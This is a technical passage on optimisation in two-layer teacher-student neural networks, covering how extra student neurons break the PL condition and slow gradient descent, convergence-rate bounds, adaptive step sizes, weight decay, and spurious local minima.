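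In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) propose this rank as an effective number of parameters. They use Gaussian inputs and train both layers of students with the same architecture as the teacher. For a linear network the rank is d, because the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs. For the activation z + cz², with k ≤ d, their formula simplifies to (d + 1)k − k(k − 1)/2. The missing k(k − 1)/2 is also the number of independent rotations that leave a purely quadratic network unchanged. For the error function, the Hessian had full rank in all their numerical tests.

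They leave the case of a student with extra neurons to future work, but the argument above gives the count for ReLU. The table is for 100 inputs and 10 teacher neurons.

| Student | Trained weights | Rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, matched width | 1,010 | 100 |
| z + cz², matched width | 1,010 | 965 |
| Error function, matched width | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| ReLU, one extra neuron, hidden weights only | 1,100 | 1,000 |

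The rank has a different meaning in the last row. In the linear network, the zero eigenvalues correspond to weight changes that leave the function unchanged. The ReLU student has 100 zero eigenvalues, but its solution set is only one-dimensional. Moving along the other 99 flat directions changes the function, but not to first order.

This already rules out the PL condition. Rebjock and Boumal showed that PL near a minimum requires the loss to grow at least quadratically with distance from the solution set, but in these 99 directions it grows more slowly.

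### Moving two neurons apart

Theorems 4 and 5 of Safran and colleagues rest on one perturbation. Suppose two student neurons α₁w⋆ and α₂w⋆, with α₁ + α₂ = 1, replace the teacher neuron w⋆. Choose a vector u of length one perpendicular to w⋆, and move the neurons to

w₁ = α₁w⋆ + εu and w₂ = α₂w⋆ − εu.

The two student neurons w₁ and w₂ still sum to w⋆. If w₁·x and w₂·x have the same sign, the pair's output still equals the teacher neuron's. If the signs differ, the pair's output is too large by the smaller of |w₁·x| and |w₂·x|. The signs differ only when x lies in a thin wedge around the hyperplane w⋆·x = 0. The probability that x lies in this wedge is of order ε, and the error there is also of order ε, so the mean squared error is of order ε · ε² = ε³.

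With a single teacher neuron and two student neurons, integrating over the wedge gives, to leading order,

f ≈ ε³/(3πα₁α₂) and ‖∇f‖ ≈ ε²/(√2 πα₁α₂).

For equal shares these are about 0.42ε³ and 0.90ε². The PL condition would require the ratio ½‖∇f‖²/f to stay above some μ > 0, but here it is only about 0.95ε. At ε = 0.01 the condition can hold only with μ below about 0.01, and at ε = 0.001 only with μ below about 0.001. (These scalings also match Xu and Du's T⁻³ convergence rate.)

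With more teacher neurons, the formula for the loss stays the same if the other student neurons stay where they were at the minimum. Those neurons now also have gradients of order ε², because the pair's output is never too small, so its errors don't average out. This makes the ratio larger, but it still shrinks in proportion to ε. No positive constant therefore bounds the ratio from below near the minimum, as Theorem 5 states.

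The printed proof of Theorem 5 gives the loss as order ε and bounds the squared gradient norm only by order ε². The terms of order ε in the loss cancel, so the loss is actually of order ε³. The theorem still holds because the squared gradient norm is of order ε⁴.

One-point strong convexity fails trivially here, because every minimum has other minima arbitrarily close to it. Safran and colleagues therefore consider only points that each neuron reaches by moving perpendicular to its own weight vector. This excludes movement along the solution set. The points w₁ and w₂ above meet this restriction, and the one-point ratio

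⟨∇f(W), W − W̃⟩/‖W − W̃‖²,

where W̃ is the original minimum, is about 0.64ε for equal shares. It tends to zero with ε, so even the restricted condition fails. That is Theorem 4.

Safran and colleagues contrast this with the function x²y², whose minima are the two coordinate axes. Like the network's loss, it isn't convex near its minima. But along the line perpendicular to the axis at a minimum (0, y) with y ≠ 0, the function is a parabola in x. It also satisfies the PL condition near every minimum except the origin. The ReLU loss violates PL near every global minimum where it is differentiable, that is, every global minimum where all student neurons are non-zero.

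### What a small loss reveals about the teacher

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the same effect with angles. In their network each student neuron outputs ‖w‖ |w·x|, so its output weight is the length of its weight vector. The teacher is a single neuron |w⋆·x| with ‖w⋆‖ = 1. With one student neuron, also of length one and at a small angle δ to w⋆, the loss is of order δ². With two student neurons at angles δ on either side of w⋆, and lengths chosen so that ‖w₁‖w₁ + ‖w₂‖w₂ = w⋆, the loss is only of order δ³.

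The written proof gives only the upper bound, but the wedge calculation gives the leading term, which is 2δ³/(3π) with two student neurons and δ²/2 with one. At δ = 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the loss is about 0.0002 with two neurons and 0.0048 with one. If the loss is one millionth, a single neuron is within about 0.08 degrees of the teacher's direction, while two neurons can each be about 1 degree away.

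Zhou and colleagues prove a bound with the same exponent for several teacher neurons. Once the loss ε is low enough, every teacher neuron has at least one student neuron within an angle of order ε^(1/3). They also split the student's error into two parts. The first depends only on the "average neuron" of each group, which is the sum of ‖wⱼ‖wⱼ over the group. Its mean square is a strongly convex function of the average neurons, as in the matched-width problem. The second part exists because neurons in a group switch on and off at slightly different inputs. In the two-neuron example, the first part is zero and the entire loss, of order δ³, comes from the second.

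### Why the loss is not even convex

Theorem 3 of Safran and colleagues states that every neighbourhood of a differentiable global minimum contains a point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, provided m > k and d > 1. Here the two neurons lean the same way:

w₁ = α₁(w⋆ + εu) and w₂ = α₂(w⋆ + εu).

Together the two student neurons act as a single neuron w⋆ + εu, which points slightly away from the teacher's direction. If the first neuron moves by z and the second by −z, their changes cancel to first order because both are active on the same inputs. The part of the Hessian that is an average of squares therefore contributes nothing to the curvature along this movement.

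What remains is the term that multiplies the residual by φ″. For the ReLU, φ″ is a spike at the kink, so this term depends only on inputs for which the two student neurons are just switching on. On these inputs the pair outputs 0 and the teacher neuron outputs max(0, w⋆·x). The residual is therefore zero or negative, and so is the curvature. If z lies in the plane of w⋆ and u, perpendicular to the leaning neurons, the curvature per unit of squared distance is

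−ε/(2πα₁α₂(1 + ε²)),

or about −0.64ε for equal shares. It is negative however small ε is.

The solution set here consists of flat pieces, so the argument that rules out convexity when there are few samples doesn't apply. That argument relies on the solution set being curved.

Negative curvature does little to hinder gradient descent at these points. When both neurons tilt in the same direction, the loss is about ε²/4 and the ratio in the PL condition is at least about 1, so gradient descent quickly corrects the tilt. Gradient descent is slow when the neurons have moved apart, because the gradient is then only of order ε².

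### One-point strong convexity in most directions

Theorem 6 of Safran and colleagues describes how much one-point curvature survives. It assumes that the student has q neurons for each teacher neuron, and considers the minimum W̃ where they all have equal shares wᵢ⋆/q. Each student neuron then moves by at most ε, perpendicular to its own weight vector. Let gᵢ be the sum of the movements in group i, and g the sum of all the gᵢ. Then

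(W − W̃)ᵀ∇²f(W)(W − W̃) ≥ ¼(‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖²) − O(ε^(5/2)).

For q = 1 this recovers the matched-width constant, since ¼(1 − 2/π) = 1/4 − 1/(2π). If all neurons in a group move together, the guaranteed curvature per unit of squared distance is q times as large. If the movements in each group cancel, the main term is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any curvature.

The error term is larger than necessary because the proof bounds the sine of the angle between neurons in a group by order √ε, while the angle is only of order ε. Using this sharper bound reduces the error to order ε³.

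The neurons' movements rarely cancel exactly in a random direction. At the minimum, each diagonal block of the Hessian is ½I, so the curvature averaged over all directions is 1/2, however many extra neurons there are. But gradient descent quickly removes the components of the error with positive curvature, so the remaining error lies increasingly in directions where the movements cancel. A statement about most directions therefore describes a random starting point better than the later stages of training.

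Safran and colleagues conjecture that the inequality holds without the error term near every global minimum, for movements in any direction. They tested this with 5, 10 and 20 teacher neurons and 2, 5 or 10 student neurons per teacher neuron. For each combination they drew 1,000 random movements and tested them both as drawn and altered to cancel within each group. The inequality held every time. The smallest curvature they found was roughly 80 to 3,700 times lower with cancellation than without it.

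However, the conjecture is slightly too strong. For the two perpendicular teacher neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1) at matched width, the shallowest direction moves the student neurons by (t, t) and (−t, −t). At t = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.00346, but the conjectured lower bound is 0.00363. The inequality also fails for smaller t, though the shortfall as a fraction of the bound shrinks in proportion to t. Splitting each neuron into equal parts that move together changes neither side, so the counterexample also applies to students with extra neurons. Random sampling would rarely come close to this direction. The conjecture may still hold with a constant smaller than 1 − 2/π.

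### A guarantee for noisy gradient descent

Theorem 7 aims to turn this partial curvature into a convergence guarantee. It covers any function f with a global minimum W̃ such that, within a distance ε ≤ 1 of W̃ for each neuron, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved and

(W − W̃)ᵀ∇²f(W)(W − W̃) ≥ λ‖g‖² for some λ > 0.

For the ReLU loss, Safran and colleagues derive this assumption from their conjecture. A weaker inequality would be enough, because λ can be any positive constant.

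The algorithm adds a small random vector to the weights at each gradient step, using the same vector for every neuron. Its purpose is to move the weights away from points where g is close to zero. For a target δ, the theorem uses noise of size δ/(4m) and a step size η below λδ²/(64L²). It states that the squared distance to W̃ is at most δ after about

64 log(1/δ)/(ηλδ²)

steps, with high probability when d is large. For δ = 0.01 this is about two trillion steps even if L = λ.

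The theorem can't be correct as stated. Two linear neurons with the loss ½‖w₁ + w₂ − c‖², where c is a fixed vector, give a counterexample. The assumption holds with λ = 1 around every minimum, but the gradient and the noise each move both neurons by the same amount, so the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. If this difference doesn't initially match its value at W̃, the weights can't converge to W̃, although they may approach another minimum. The proof includes the progress that a gradient step makes in undoing the noise but omits the distance that the noise added.

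A correct version would have to bound the loss or the distance to the nearest minimum. Safran and colleagues suggest separate noise for each neuron, but that would not make the weights converge to one chosen minimum in this example either. The inequality of Zhou and colleagues suggests that noise may be unnecessary. In their absolute-value network, the gradient is never zero when the loss is low but positive.

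### Why few samples can still give a linear rate

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove linear convergence for a network that they call overparameterised, while Safran and colleagues prove that the PL condition fails for an overparameterised network. The results don't conflict, because the network that Soltanolkotabi and colleagues study has more weights than samples but no extra neurons. Their theorem also concerns the empirical loss on at most order d² samples.

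The theorem's rate, 1 − cαd/n per step with step size α, corresponds to a PL constant of order d/n. For a fixed input dimension d, this constant shrinks as the training set size n grows, and the theorem stops applying at some finite n. The Jacobian argument behind it fails completely once n exceeds the number of weights, because the n columns of J are then linearly dependent. The argument therefore gives no information about the population loss.

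At matched width, JJᵀ can be positive definite once JᵀJ no longer is, so the loss can still be strongly convex. With extra neurons, both matrices can fail to be positive definite. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) calculates the Hessian's rank at zero-loss points of such networks. Each sample contributes a matrix of rank one, and additional neurons with the same weight vector don't increase the total rank. The same is true of ReLU neurons whose weight vectors point in the same direction, so at a split copy of a ReLU teacher the rank of J is at most kd, although the student has md hidden weights.

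| Samples | Matched width, at the teacher | Extra neurons, at a split copy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ kd | JᵀJ can be positive definite, which gives PL | JᵀJ can be positive definite, which gives PL |
| n > kd | JJᵀ can be positive definite, which gives strong convexity | Neither matrix is positive definite |

With 100 inputs, 10 teacher neurons and 11 student neurons, the Jacobian argument fails at a split copy of the teacher when there are more than 1,000 samples. It therefore fails with 1,050 samples, even though the student has 1,100 hidden weights. The student may also fit those samples perfectly with weights that don't reproduce the teacher, and J can still have full column rank at those weights.

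## How fast does gradient descent converge with extra neurons?

When the student has extra neurons, gradient descent can still converge to zero loss, but the loss falls as an inverse power of the number of steps instead of exponentially. The exponent depends on how fast the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero.

### From a gradient bound to a rate

The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, where a time t corresponds to about t/η steps of gradient descent with a small step size η. If L(t) is the loss at time t, then

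dL/dt = −‖∇f‖².

Under the PL condition the right-hand side is at most −cL for some c > 0, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−ct). With extra neurons only weaker inequalities hold. Zhou and colleagues prove that ‖∇f‖ ≥ κf near zero loss, so the worst case is

dL/dt = −cL², with c = κ².

Dividing by −L² turns the left-hand side into the derivative of 1/L. Therefore 1/L(t) = 1/L(0) + ct, and the loss falls like 1/t.

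For a single ReLU teacher neuron, Xu and Du prove that ‖∇f‖ is at least a constant times f^(2/3). The worst case is then dL/dt = −cL^(4/3). The derivative of L^(−1/3) is c/3, so

L(t) = (L(0)^(−1/3) + ct/3)⁻³,

which falls like t⁻³.

Smooth activations give a rate between these two. Suppose two copies of a smooth neuron share its output weight and move apart by ε. The first-order changes cancel, so the output changes by order ε², the loss f is of order ε⁴ and its gradient is of order ε³. The gradient norm is therefore of order f^(3/4), so f falls like t⁻². Xu and Du mention simulations by Richert and colleagues with error-function neurons that show this rate.

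The table compares the worst cases, starting from L(0) = 1 with c = 1.

| Gradient norm at least of order | Loss at time t | Time to reach 10⁻⁶ | Time to reach 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| f^(1/2) (PL) | e^(−t) | 14 | 28 |
| f^(2/3) | (1 + t/3)⁻³ | 297 | 30,000 |
| f^(3/4) | (1 + t/2)⁻² | 2,000 | 2 million |
| f | 1/(1 + t) | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The actual constants are easy to find for one ReLU teacher neuron w⋆ of length one and two student neurons at w⋆/2 + εu and w⋆/2 − εu, the example that violates the PL condition. To leading order, gradient flow gives

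dε/dt = −(2/π)ε²,

so ε ≈ π/(2t) and L ≈ π²/(6t³). The loss reaches 10⁻⁶ at t ≈ 118 and 10⁻¹² at t ≈ 11,800. A single student neuron close to w⋆ has a loss that falls like e^(−t), so it needs only the times in the first row. With a step size of 0.05, which Xu and Du used in their simulations, reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 2,400 steps with two student neurons and 280 with one.

### A local guarantee for several teacher neurons

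Zhou and colleagues' Theorem 3 allows any number k of teacher neurons and any student width m ≥ k. Let w_min and w_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest teacher weight vectors, and Δ the smallest angle between two of their lines. There is a threshold ε₀, polynomial in Δ, w_min, 1/k and 1/w_max, such that

‖∇f(W)‖ ≥ κ f(W) whenever f(W) ≤ ε₀,

with κ of order 1/√(k w_max). By Theorem 4, gradient descent from a loss below ε₀ reaches loss ε within order k w_max/(ηε) steps, for any step size η up to order 1/(k w_max). None of these quantities depends on the student's width. As the loss goes to zero, every student neuron that keeps a positive length turns towards the line of some teacher neuron.

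The proof constructs a target W̃ for the current weights. Each student neuron close to a teacher neuron should move towards a share of it, and each distant student neuron should move towards zero. Leaving aside a rescaling that the architecture requires, Zhou and colleagues show that

⟨∇f(W), W − W̃⟩ ≥ f(W).

This inequality resembles one-point strong convexity, but the right-hand side is the loss instead of the squared distance, and the target changes with the weights. The left-hand side is at most ‖∇f‖ times the distance to the target. That distance is at most of order √(k w_max), which gives κ.

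Xu and Du improve the exponent by choosing a closer target. With a single teacher neuron w⋆, they set each student neuron's target to its current share of w⋆. The distance to this target is only of order f^(1/3), so the gradient norm is at least of order f/f^(1/3) = f^(2/3).

### What the modified architecture does

Zhou and colleagues use absolute-value neurons to avoid the ambiguity of ReLU networks. A ReLU problem reduces to theirs if the student first fits the best linear function of the input, because subtracting that function from a ReLU teacher leaves exactly ½ Σᵢ |wᵢ⋆·x|.

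Each student neuron's output weight is its length ‖wⱼ‖. This weight is never negative, so two student neurons cannot cancel each other. With fixed output weights, the curvature of the loss grows without bound as a student neuron shrinks to zero. Using the length as the weight removes this singularity because the neuron's output, ‖wⱼ‖ |wⱼ·x|, then shrinks with the square of its length.

This choice also has a drawback, because short neurons learn slowly. Suppose a stray neuron has a small length s and points away from every teacher neuron, while the other student neurons are set to minimise the loss given that neuron. The stray neuron adds an error of order s² to the output, so the loss f is of order s⁴ and the gradient norm is of order s³, or f^(3/4). Xu and Du's exponent of 2/3 therefore cannot hold everywhere in this architecture. They prove their inequality under the assumption that all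 student neurons have similar lengths.

### How low must the starting loss be?

The threshold is polynomial, but the powers are enormous. The appendix gives it as a constant times

Δ³⁶ w_min⁸⁰ / (k¹⁶² w_max⁷⁸).

For two perpendicular teacher neurons of length one, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴² times the constant. The powers are high because the proof requires an error term of order f^(25/24) to be smaller than f. The error term is smaller only by a factor of f^(1/24), so isolating f raises every other factor in the condition to the 24th power.

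Theorem 5 gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first draws the directions of the student neurons at random and fits their lengths by least squares. Some student neuron must land close to every teacher neuron, so the required width is of order

(k w_max/√ε₀)^d · k log(1/δ),

where δ is the permitted failure probability. The second method first estimates the subspace that the teacher's weight vectors span and then draws directions inside it. This replaces the exponent d with k, and uses order d k⁶ w_max⁴/ε₀² samples, up to logarithms. Even with the second method, the example with two perpendicular teacher neurons requires more than 10⁴² student neurons if all unspecified constants are 1. The convergence theorem therefore applies to students with only a few extra neurons, but the proven initialisations produce very wide ones.

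Finite data add a further cost. Theorem 6 uses a fresh batch for every step, with a batch size of order

k⁵ w_max⁵ d²/(ηε³δ).

For a fixed step size and teacher, the total number of samples grows like d²/ε⁴, whereas the total Zhong and colleagues needed at matched width grows only like d log(1/ε).

### The three phases from a small random start

Xu and Du's upper bound does not assume a good starting point. Their student has m ≥ 2 ReLU neurons with output weights of 1, and gradient descent runs on the population loss. All student weights start as independent normal numbers with a small standard deviation σ. After a warm-up of order log(m)/(mη) steps, the loss T steps later is at most of order

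m⁴‖w⋆‖²/(ηT)³.

In the initial alignment phase, the student's output is negligible, so the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron's update is approximately a positive combination of its own direction and w⋆, so the neuron grows and turns towards the teacher. Its angle to the teacher starts between 60 and 120 degrees and becomes very small. By the end of the phase, the neurons' components along w⋆ differ by at most a factor of two.

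By the **growth phase**, the neurons point almost the same way, but their combined length is too short. Let H be the teacher's length minus the sum of the student neurons' components along w⋆. Every neuron receives nearly the same update, and each step multiplies H by about 1 − mη/2. Wider students (larger m) therefore complete this phase in fewer steps at the same step size η. The angle θᵢ between neuron i and the teacher can increase because of the other neurons' angles, so Xu and Du bound the sum of sin²(θᵢ/2) over all neurons.

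The exponential phase ends when H is so small that the remaining angles matter. Convergence is then slower, and the inequality with exponent 2/3 determines its rate. The proof must also show that every neuron stays away from zero, where the curvature is unbounded. The exponent helps with this because if the loss falls like T⁻³, the gradient norms fall like T⁻², so their sum is finite and no neuron moves far. With only Zhou and colleagues' inequality, the gradient norms could fall like 1/T, and their sum would diverge.

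Theorem 9 requires an initialisation far too small for practical use. The typical initial length of a neuron, σ√d, must be at most of order m^(−4226)‖w⋆‖. For two student neurons and a teacher of length one, that is about 10⁻¹²⁷², while the smallest positive number in double precision is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The simulations used a much larger initialisation, with σ = 0.1, and the loss still approached a T⁻³ decay.

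### Why the loss cannot fall faster

Xu and Du also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow. Let zᵢ be the part of student neuron wᵢ that is perpendicular to the teacher, and define the potential function

Z = Σ_{i<j} ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖.

Z measures how far the student neurons have moved apart sideways. In the two-neuron example Z = 2ε, so dZ/dt = −Z²/π. For general widths, Xu and Du show that Z decreases at a rate of at most a constant times Z², so Z is at least of order 1/t. They also show that the loss is at least of order Z³/(m⁵‖w⋆‖), which gives the t⁻³ lower bound. With one student neuron, Z is always zero and nothing prevents exponential convergence.

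Some special starts avoid the slowdown. If all student neurons point along w⋆, only their total length needs correcting. If they are all identical, they behave like a single neuron. In both cases Z stays at zero and the loss falls exponentially. A random start has probability zero of satisfying either condition. The second case is also unstable, because gradient flow increases the largest angle between the sideways parts when it is below 90 degrees, so nearly identical neurons separate.

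The upper and lower bounds have the same power of time, but the upper bound contains m⁴ and the lower bound m⁻¹⁷, where m is the number of student neurons. They show that convergence differs sharply between one student neuron and two, but not whether it is slower with ten than with two.

### Longer steps restore a nearly linear rate

The lower bound applies to infinitely small steps, and the simulations with a constant step size agree with it. Step sizes that grow during training can converge much faster. For example, on the function x⁴/4, gradient descent with a constant step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηx² at each step, and this factor approaches 1 as x shrinks. Polyak's rule sets the step size to the remaining loss divided by the squared gradient norm, which is 1/(4x²) here. Each step then multiplies x by 3/4, so about 12 steps reduce the loss by a factor of a million.

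Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, extend this idea to functions of many variables. Near a minimum, such functions can have a curved surface, which they call a ravine, along which the loss rises slowly. The loss rises quadratically on either side of it. Long steps are useful along the ravine but unstable across it. Their algorithm therefore takes many short steps of constant size to bring the weights back to the ravine, then one long Polyak step.

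In the two-neuron ReLU example, a long step is a Polyak step, which has size π/(6ε) at separation ε. The separation decreases at rate (2/π)ε², so one long step shortens it by a third to leading order and multiplies the loss by 8/27. The same step multiplies any error across the ravine by a factor of order 1/ε, so short steps must shrink that error before each long step, which takes of order log(1/ε) of them. Reaching a distance ε from the minimum takes of order log(1/ε) long steps, so the total number of steps is of order log²(1/ε).

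Davis and colleagues prove this count for any smooth function that grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the distance to its minimum, provided the method starts close enough. If the function has many minima, its Hessian must also have the same rank at all nearby minima. For ReLU networks, they verify these conditions for one teacher neuron and two student neurons. They tested this case with 100 inputs, using 50 rounds of 100 short steps. The loss converged almost linearly, whereas it converged sublinearly with constant steps alone or Polyak steps alone.

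The method also covers matrix problems in which the factor has more columns than the rank of the target. Davis and colleagues tested it on a 100 × 100 target of rank two, using a factor with four columns, and again found nearly linear convergence. Quadratic networks with extra neurons have the same structure. A surplus neuron of length s changes the student's matrix by order s² and the loss by order s⁴, so gradient descent with a small constant step size reduces the loss only at a rate of T⁻² after T steps.

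Polyak's rule requires the minimum loss. That is zero for a noiseless teacher but unknown for most real data.

### Does weight decay help?

A penalty on the size of the weights can restore the PL condition. In the two-neuron example, the student neurons have a combined length of √(1 + 4ε²), or about 1 + 2ε². Adding λ times this length to the loss therefore adds a term of about 2λε², which gives the loss the quadratic growth it lacked in the direction where the neurons move apart.

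Chizat (2019), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, proves a general result of this kind by describing the network as a distribution of neurons and penalising the distribution's total weight. Near the lowest value of the penalised objective, a PL-type inequality holds for any number of neurons, and gradient descent converges exponentially. The theorem assumes that the penalised problem has a unique solution with finitely many neurons, and that certain curvature matrices at this solution are positive definite. Chizat notes that it is unclear how to verify these assumptions in advance for neural networks. The theorem's smoothness assumptions also exclude the ReLU.

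Exponential convergence to the penalised solution does not mean faster recovery of the teacher. In the two-neuron example, the penalty shortens the combined student to length 1 − 2λ, which leaves a loss of λ². The separation now follows

dε/dt ≈ −(2/π)ε² − 2λε,

and the exponential term dominates only once ε is below πλ. For λ = 0.001, the separation at that point contributes about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ to the loss, while the shortening contributes 10⁻⁶. A fixed penalty therefore speeds up training only after the separation has stopped being the main source of error.

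Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, reduce the penalty gradually to recover the teacher itself. They train both layers of a ReLU student whose output weights can have either sign, along with a linear term. With mixed signs, two neurons with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights cancel exactly, and the squared loss does not shrink them. Weight decay does. It also pushes the two layers towards equal sizes, and it then penalises the product of the size of each neuron's output weight and the length of its hidden weight vector, which favours solutions with few distinct directions.

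Let ζ be the gap between the penalised objective and its lowest possible value for a network of any width. For ζ between order λ² and order λ^(9/5), Lemma 6 gives

‖∇L_λ‖² ≥ c ζ⁴/λ²,

where L_λ is the penalised objective and c depends only on the teacher. Integrating this bound shows that gradient flow needs a time of order λ⁻⁴ to bring ζ down to order λ². The algorithm then halves λ and continues. Since the penalised solution has a squared loss of order λ², reaching loss ε requires λ of order √ε and a time of order 1/ε². The permitted step size is of order λ¹²/d³, so this takes of order d³/ε⁸ steps.

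The guaranteed convergence is much slower than Xu and Du's, but the result covers several teacher neurons and output weights of both signs. It also shows that, in the limit, every student neuron either aligns with a teacher neuron or vanishes. The final stage works for any student at least as wide as the teacher, if the penalised objective starts close enough to its lowest value.

### Why do wider networks train faster in some experiments?

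Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, report that extra width improves the conditioning of the Hessian and reduces the number of steps needed to converge. In their main one-hidden-layer experiments, the teacher had 8 inputs, 8 hidden neurons and 8 outputs, and the students had 8, 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. They trained five students for each configuration on fresh Gaussian inputs, using ReLU or sigmoid activations and stochastic gradient descent or the adaptive optimiser Adam. They also trained deeper networks.

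The theory concerns minima at which several student neurons together reproduce one teacher neuron. At zero loss, the Hessian of the wider network has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K^(1/2)HK^(1/2), where H is the Hessian of the narrow network and K is a diagonal matrix. When a neuron is split evenly into q copies, K scales the curvature by q for the weights divided among the copies and by 1/q for the weights duplicated in each copy. If one layer has much higher curvature than the other, this rescaling can bring the two curvatures closer together.

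The benefit depends on training both layers. When only the hidden ReLU weights are trained and every teacher neuron splits into q equal parts, all non-zero eigenvalues grow by the same factor q, so their ratios don't change. Safran and colleagues study this setting, and Xu and Du study it with a single teacher neuron.

Sareen and colleagues also state that an even split preserves the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. That holds only if a neuron has as many incoming as outgoing weights, as in their one-hidden-layer networks if biases are left out. With d inputs and one output, an even split into two copies multiplies the product by 2^(d−1) if each copy halves the incoming weights, and divides it by 2^(d−1) if each copy keeps them unchanged.

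The two sets of results concern different parts of the loss surface. Sareen and colleagues define the condition number as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest positive one, so it excludes the flat directions, where the eigenvalue is zero. With extra ReLU neurons, most flat directions leave the set of equivalent solutions, although Sareen and colleagues argue that flat directions typically run along it. Xu and Du's slow phase takes place in directions that leave the set. Sareen and colleagues' own estimate of how likely a random start is to land near a minimum includes a fourth-order growth term for the flat direction that splitting creates.

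They also measure speed only until the loss falls below 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas Xu and Du describe the limit of zero loss. In the two-neuron ReLU example, the leading-order formula reaches that cut-off at time 32, compared with about 10 for exponential decay from a loss of 1. It therefore takes about 3 times as long to reach the cut-off, but over 400 times as long to reach a loss of 10⁻¹². At a moderate cut-off, a faster early phase or better conditioning could easily outweigh the slow final phase. Matched-width students with several neurons can also settle at bad local minima, as in the simulations of Huang and colleagues. A single student neuron learning a single teacher neuron is a much easier baseline.

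The results are therefore compatible, since extra width can reduce the number of steps to a moderate loss and still slow the final approach to zero. Sareen and colleagues describe their analysis as an existence result, because it shows that well-conditioned minima exist but not that gradient descent finds them. They checked their Hessian formula on small networks trained to zero loss with L-BFGS, which unlike gradient descent uses estimates of curvature, so those runs provide little evidence about gradient descent's final rate.

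Their transformer experiment comes closest to measuring a final rate. It measured the slope of the loss on logarithmic axes late in training, and this slope improved with width. But those students were trained with Adam, whose step sizes adapt to the gradients, so Xu and Du's lower bound doesn't apply. A direct test would continue the one-hidden-layer runs with a constant step size to losses of 10⁻¹⁰ or below. If the slowdown extends to several teacher neurons, the matched-width students that avoid bad minima should eventually reach lower losses than the wider ones.

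## Can gradient descent reach the good region from a random start?

Gradient descent often reaches the good region from a random start, but when the student and teacher have the same width, it fails more often as the networks get wider. The local theorems apply only once the weights are near a solution, so they don't establish how often training gets there. A random start is far from a solution because, in high dimension, random student neurons are almost perpendicular to the teacher's. If all neurons have length one, the starting distance from W⋆ is about 1.4 times the size of W⋆. For five perpendicular ReLU neurons, Zhong and colleagues' curvature theorem applies within a distance of about 0.03% of the size of W⋆, times an unspecified constant.

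### Bad local minima at matched width

A spurious local minimum is a local minimum with a higher loss than the global one. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proved that the population loss has such minima for every matched width from 6 to 20. The teacher's ReLU neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length one and output weights of 1, which makes it as well-conditioned as a teacher can be. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

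They had no formula for the minima, so they used a computer-assisted proof. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point W with positive loss, then showed that a true local minimum lies nearby. Suppose the gradient norm at W is g, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is h > 0, and the third derivatives near W are at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

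−gt + ht²/2 − Bt³/6.

If g is tiny, this is positive everywhere on some small sphere around W. The lowest point in the ball it encloses therefore can't lie on the sphere, so it is a local minimum. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with guaranteed-precision arithmetic. In every case the minimum was within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the point gradient descent had found.

The result also holds when the input has more dimensions than there are neurons. It extends to teachers with random Gaussian weights, with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in d, because such weight vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

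In the six-neuron example, five student neurons lie close to five teacher neurons. The sixth student neuron points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60 along it. Each of the other five compensates with a component of 0.31 along that teacher neuron. The loss is 0.025, so the student explains about 98% of the variance in the labels even though it has not recovered the teacher.

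The smallest Hessian eigenvalue there is 0.0047, so the loss is strongly convex around this point too. Gradient descent started nearby with a small enough step size converges to it exponentially fast, as it does to the teacher.

### How often training gets stuck

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent on the population loss 1,000 times for each combination of teacher and student width up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

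| Teacher neurons | Matched width | One extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18.0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

When the student and teacher both had 20 neurons, 94% of runs got stuck, so finding the teacher would take about 17 random starts on average. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended at a spurious minimum. But student width never exceeded 20, and the benefit of one extra neuron faded quickly as the teacher grew, so the experiment doesn't show that two extra neurons are enough for larger teachers.

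### Why an extra neuron helps

Safran and colleagues explain part of this benefit by splitting neurons. At a spurious minimum, replacing one student neuron wᵢ with αwᵢ and (1 − α)wᵢ leaves the gradient at zero. If one copy then moves by z and the other by −z, their first-order effects cancel, as they do near a split global minimum. The remaining curvature comes from the residual r(x) and equals

zᵀSᵢz/(α(1 − α)), where Sᵢ = E[r(x) φ″(wᵢ·x) xxᵀ].

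Before the split, the Hessian block for neuron i was ½I + Sᵢ. At a minimum this block has no negative eigenvalues, but Sᵢ alone can have eigenvalues as low as −½. Moving a single neuron doesn't lower the loss, because the ½I offsets this negative curvature. Moving two copies in opposite directions cancels the ½I, so the loss falls when they move along an eigenvector of Sᵢ with a negative eigenvalue.

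Theorem 9 of Safran and colleagues states that if Sᵢ has a negative eigenvalue, splitting neuron i turns a differentiable spurious minimum into a saddle point for every α between 0 and 1. Adding a neuron with zero weights also destroys the minimum. Theorem 8 shows that at least one neuron can be split with this effect if the student has at most k neurons and their lengths add up to at most k.

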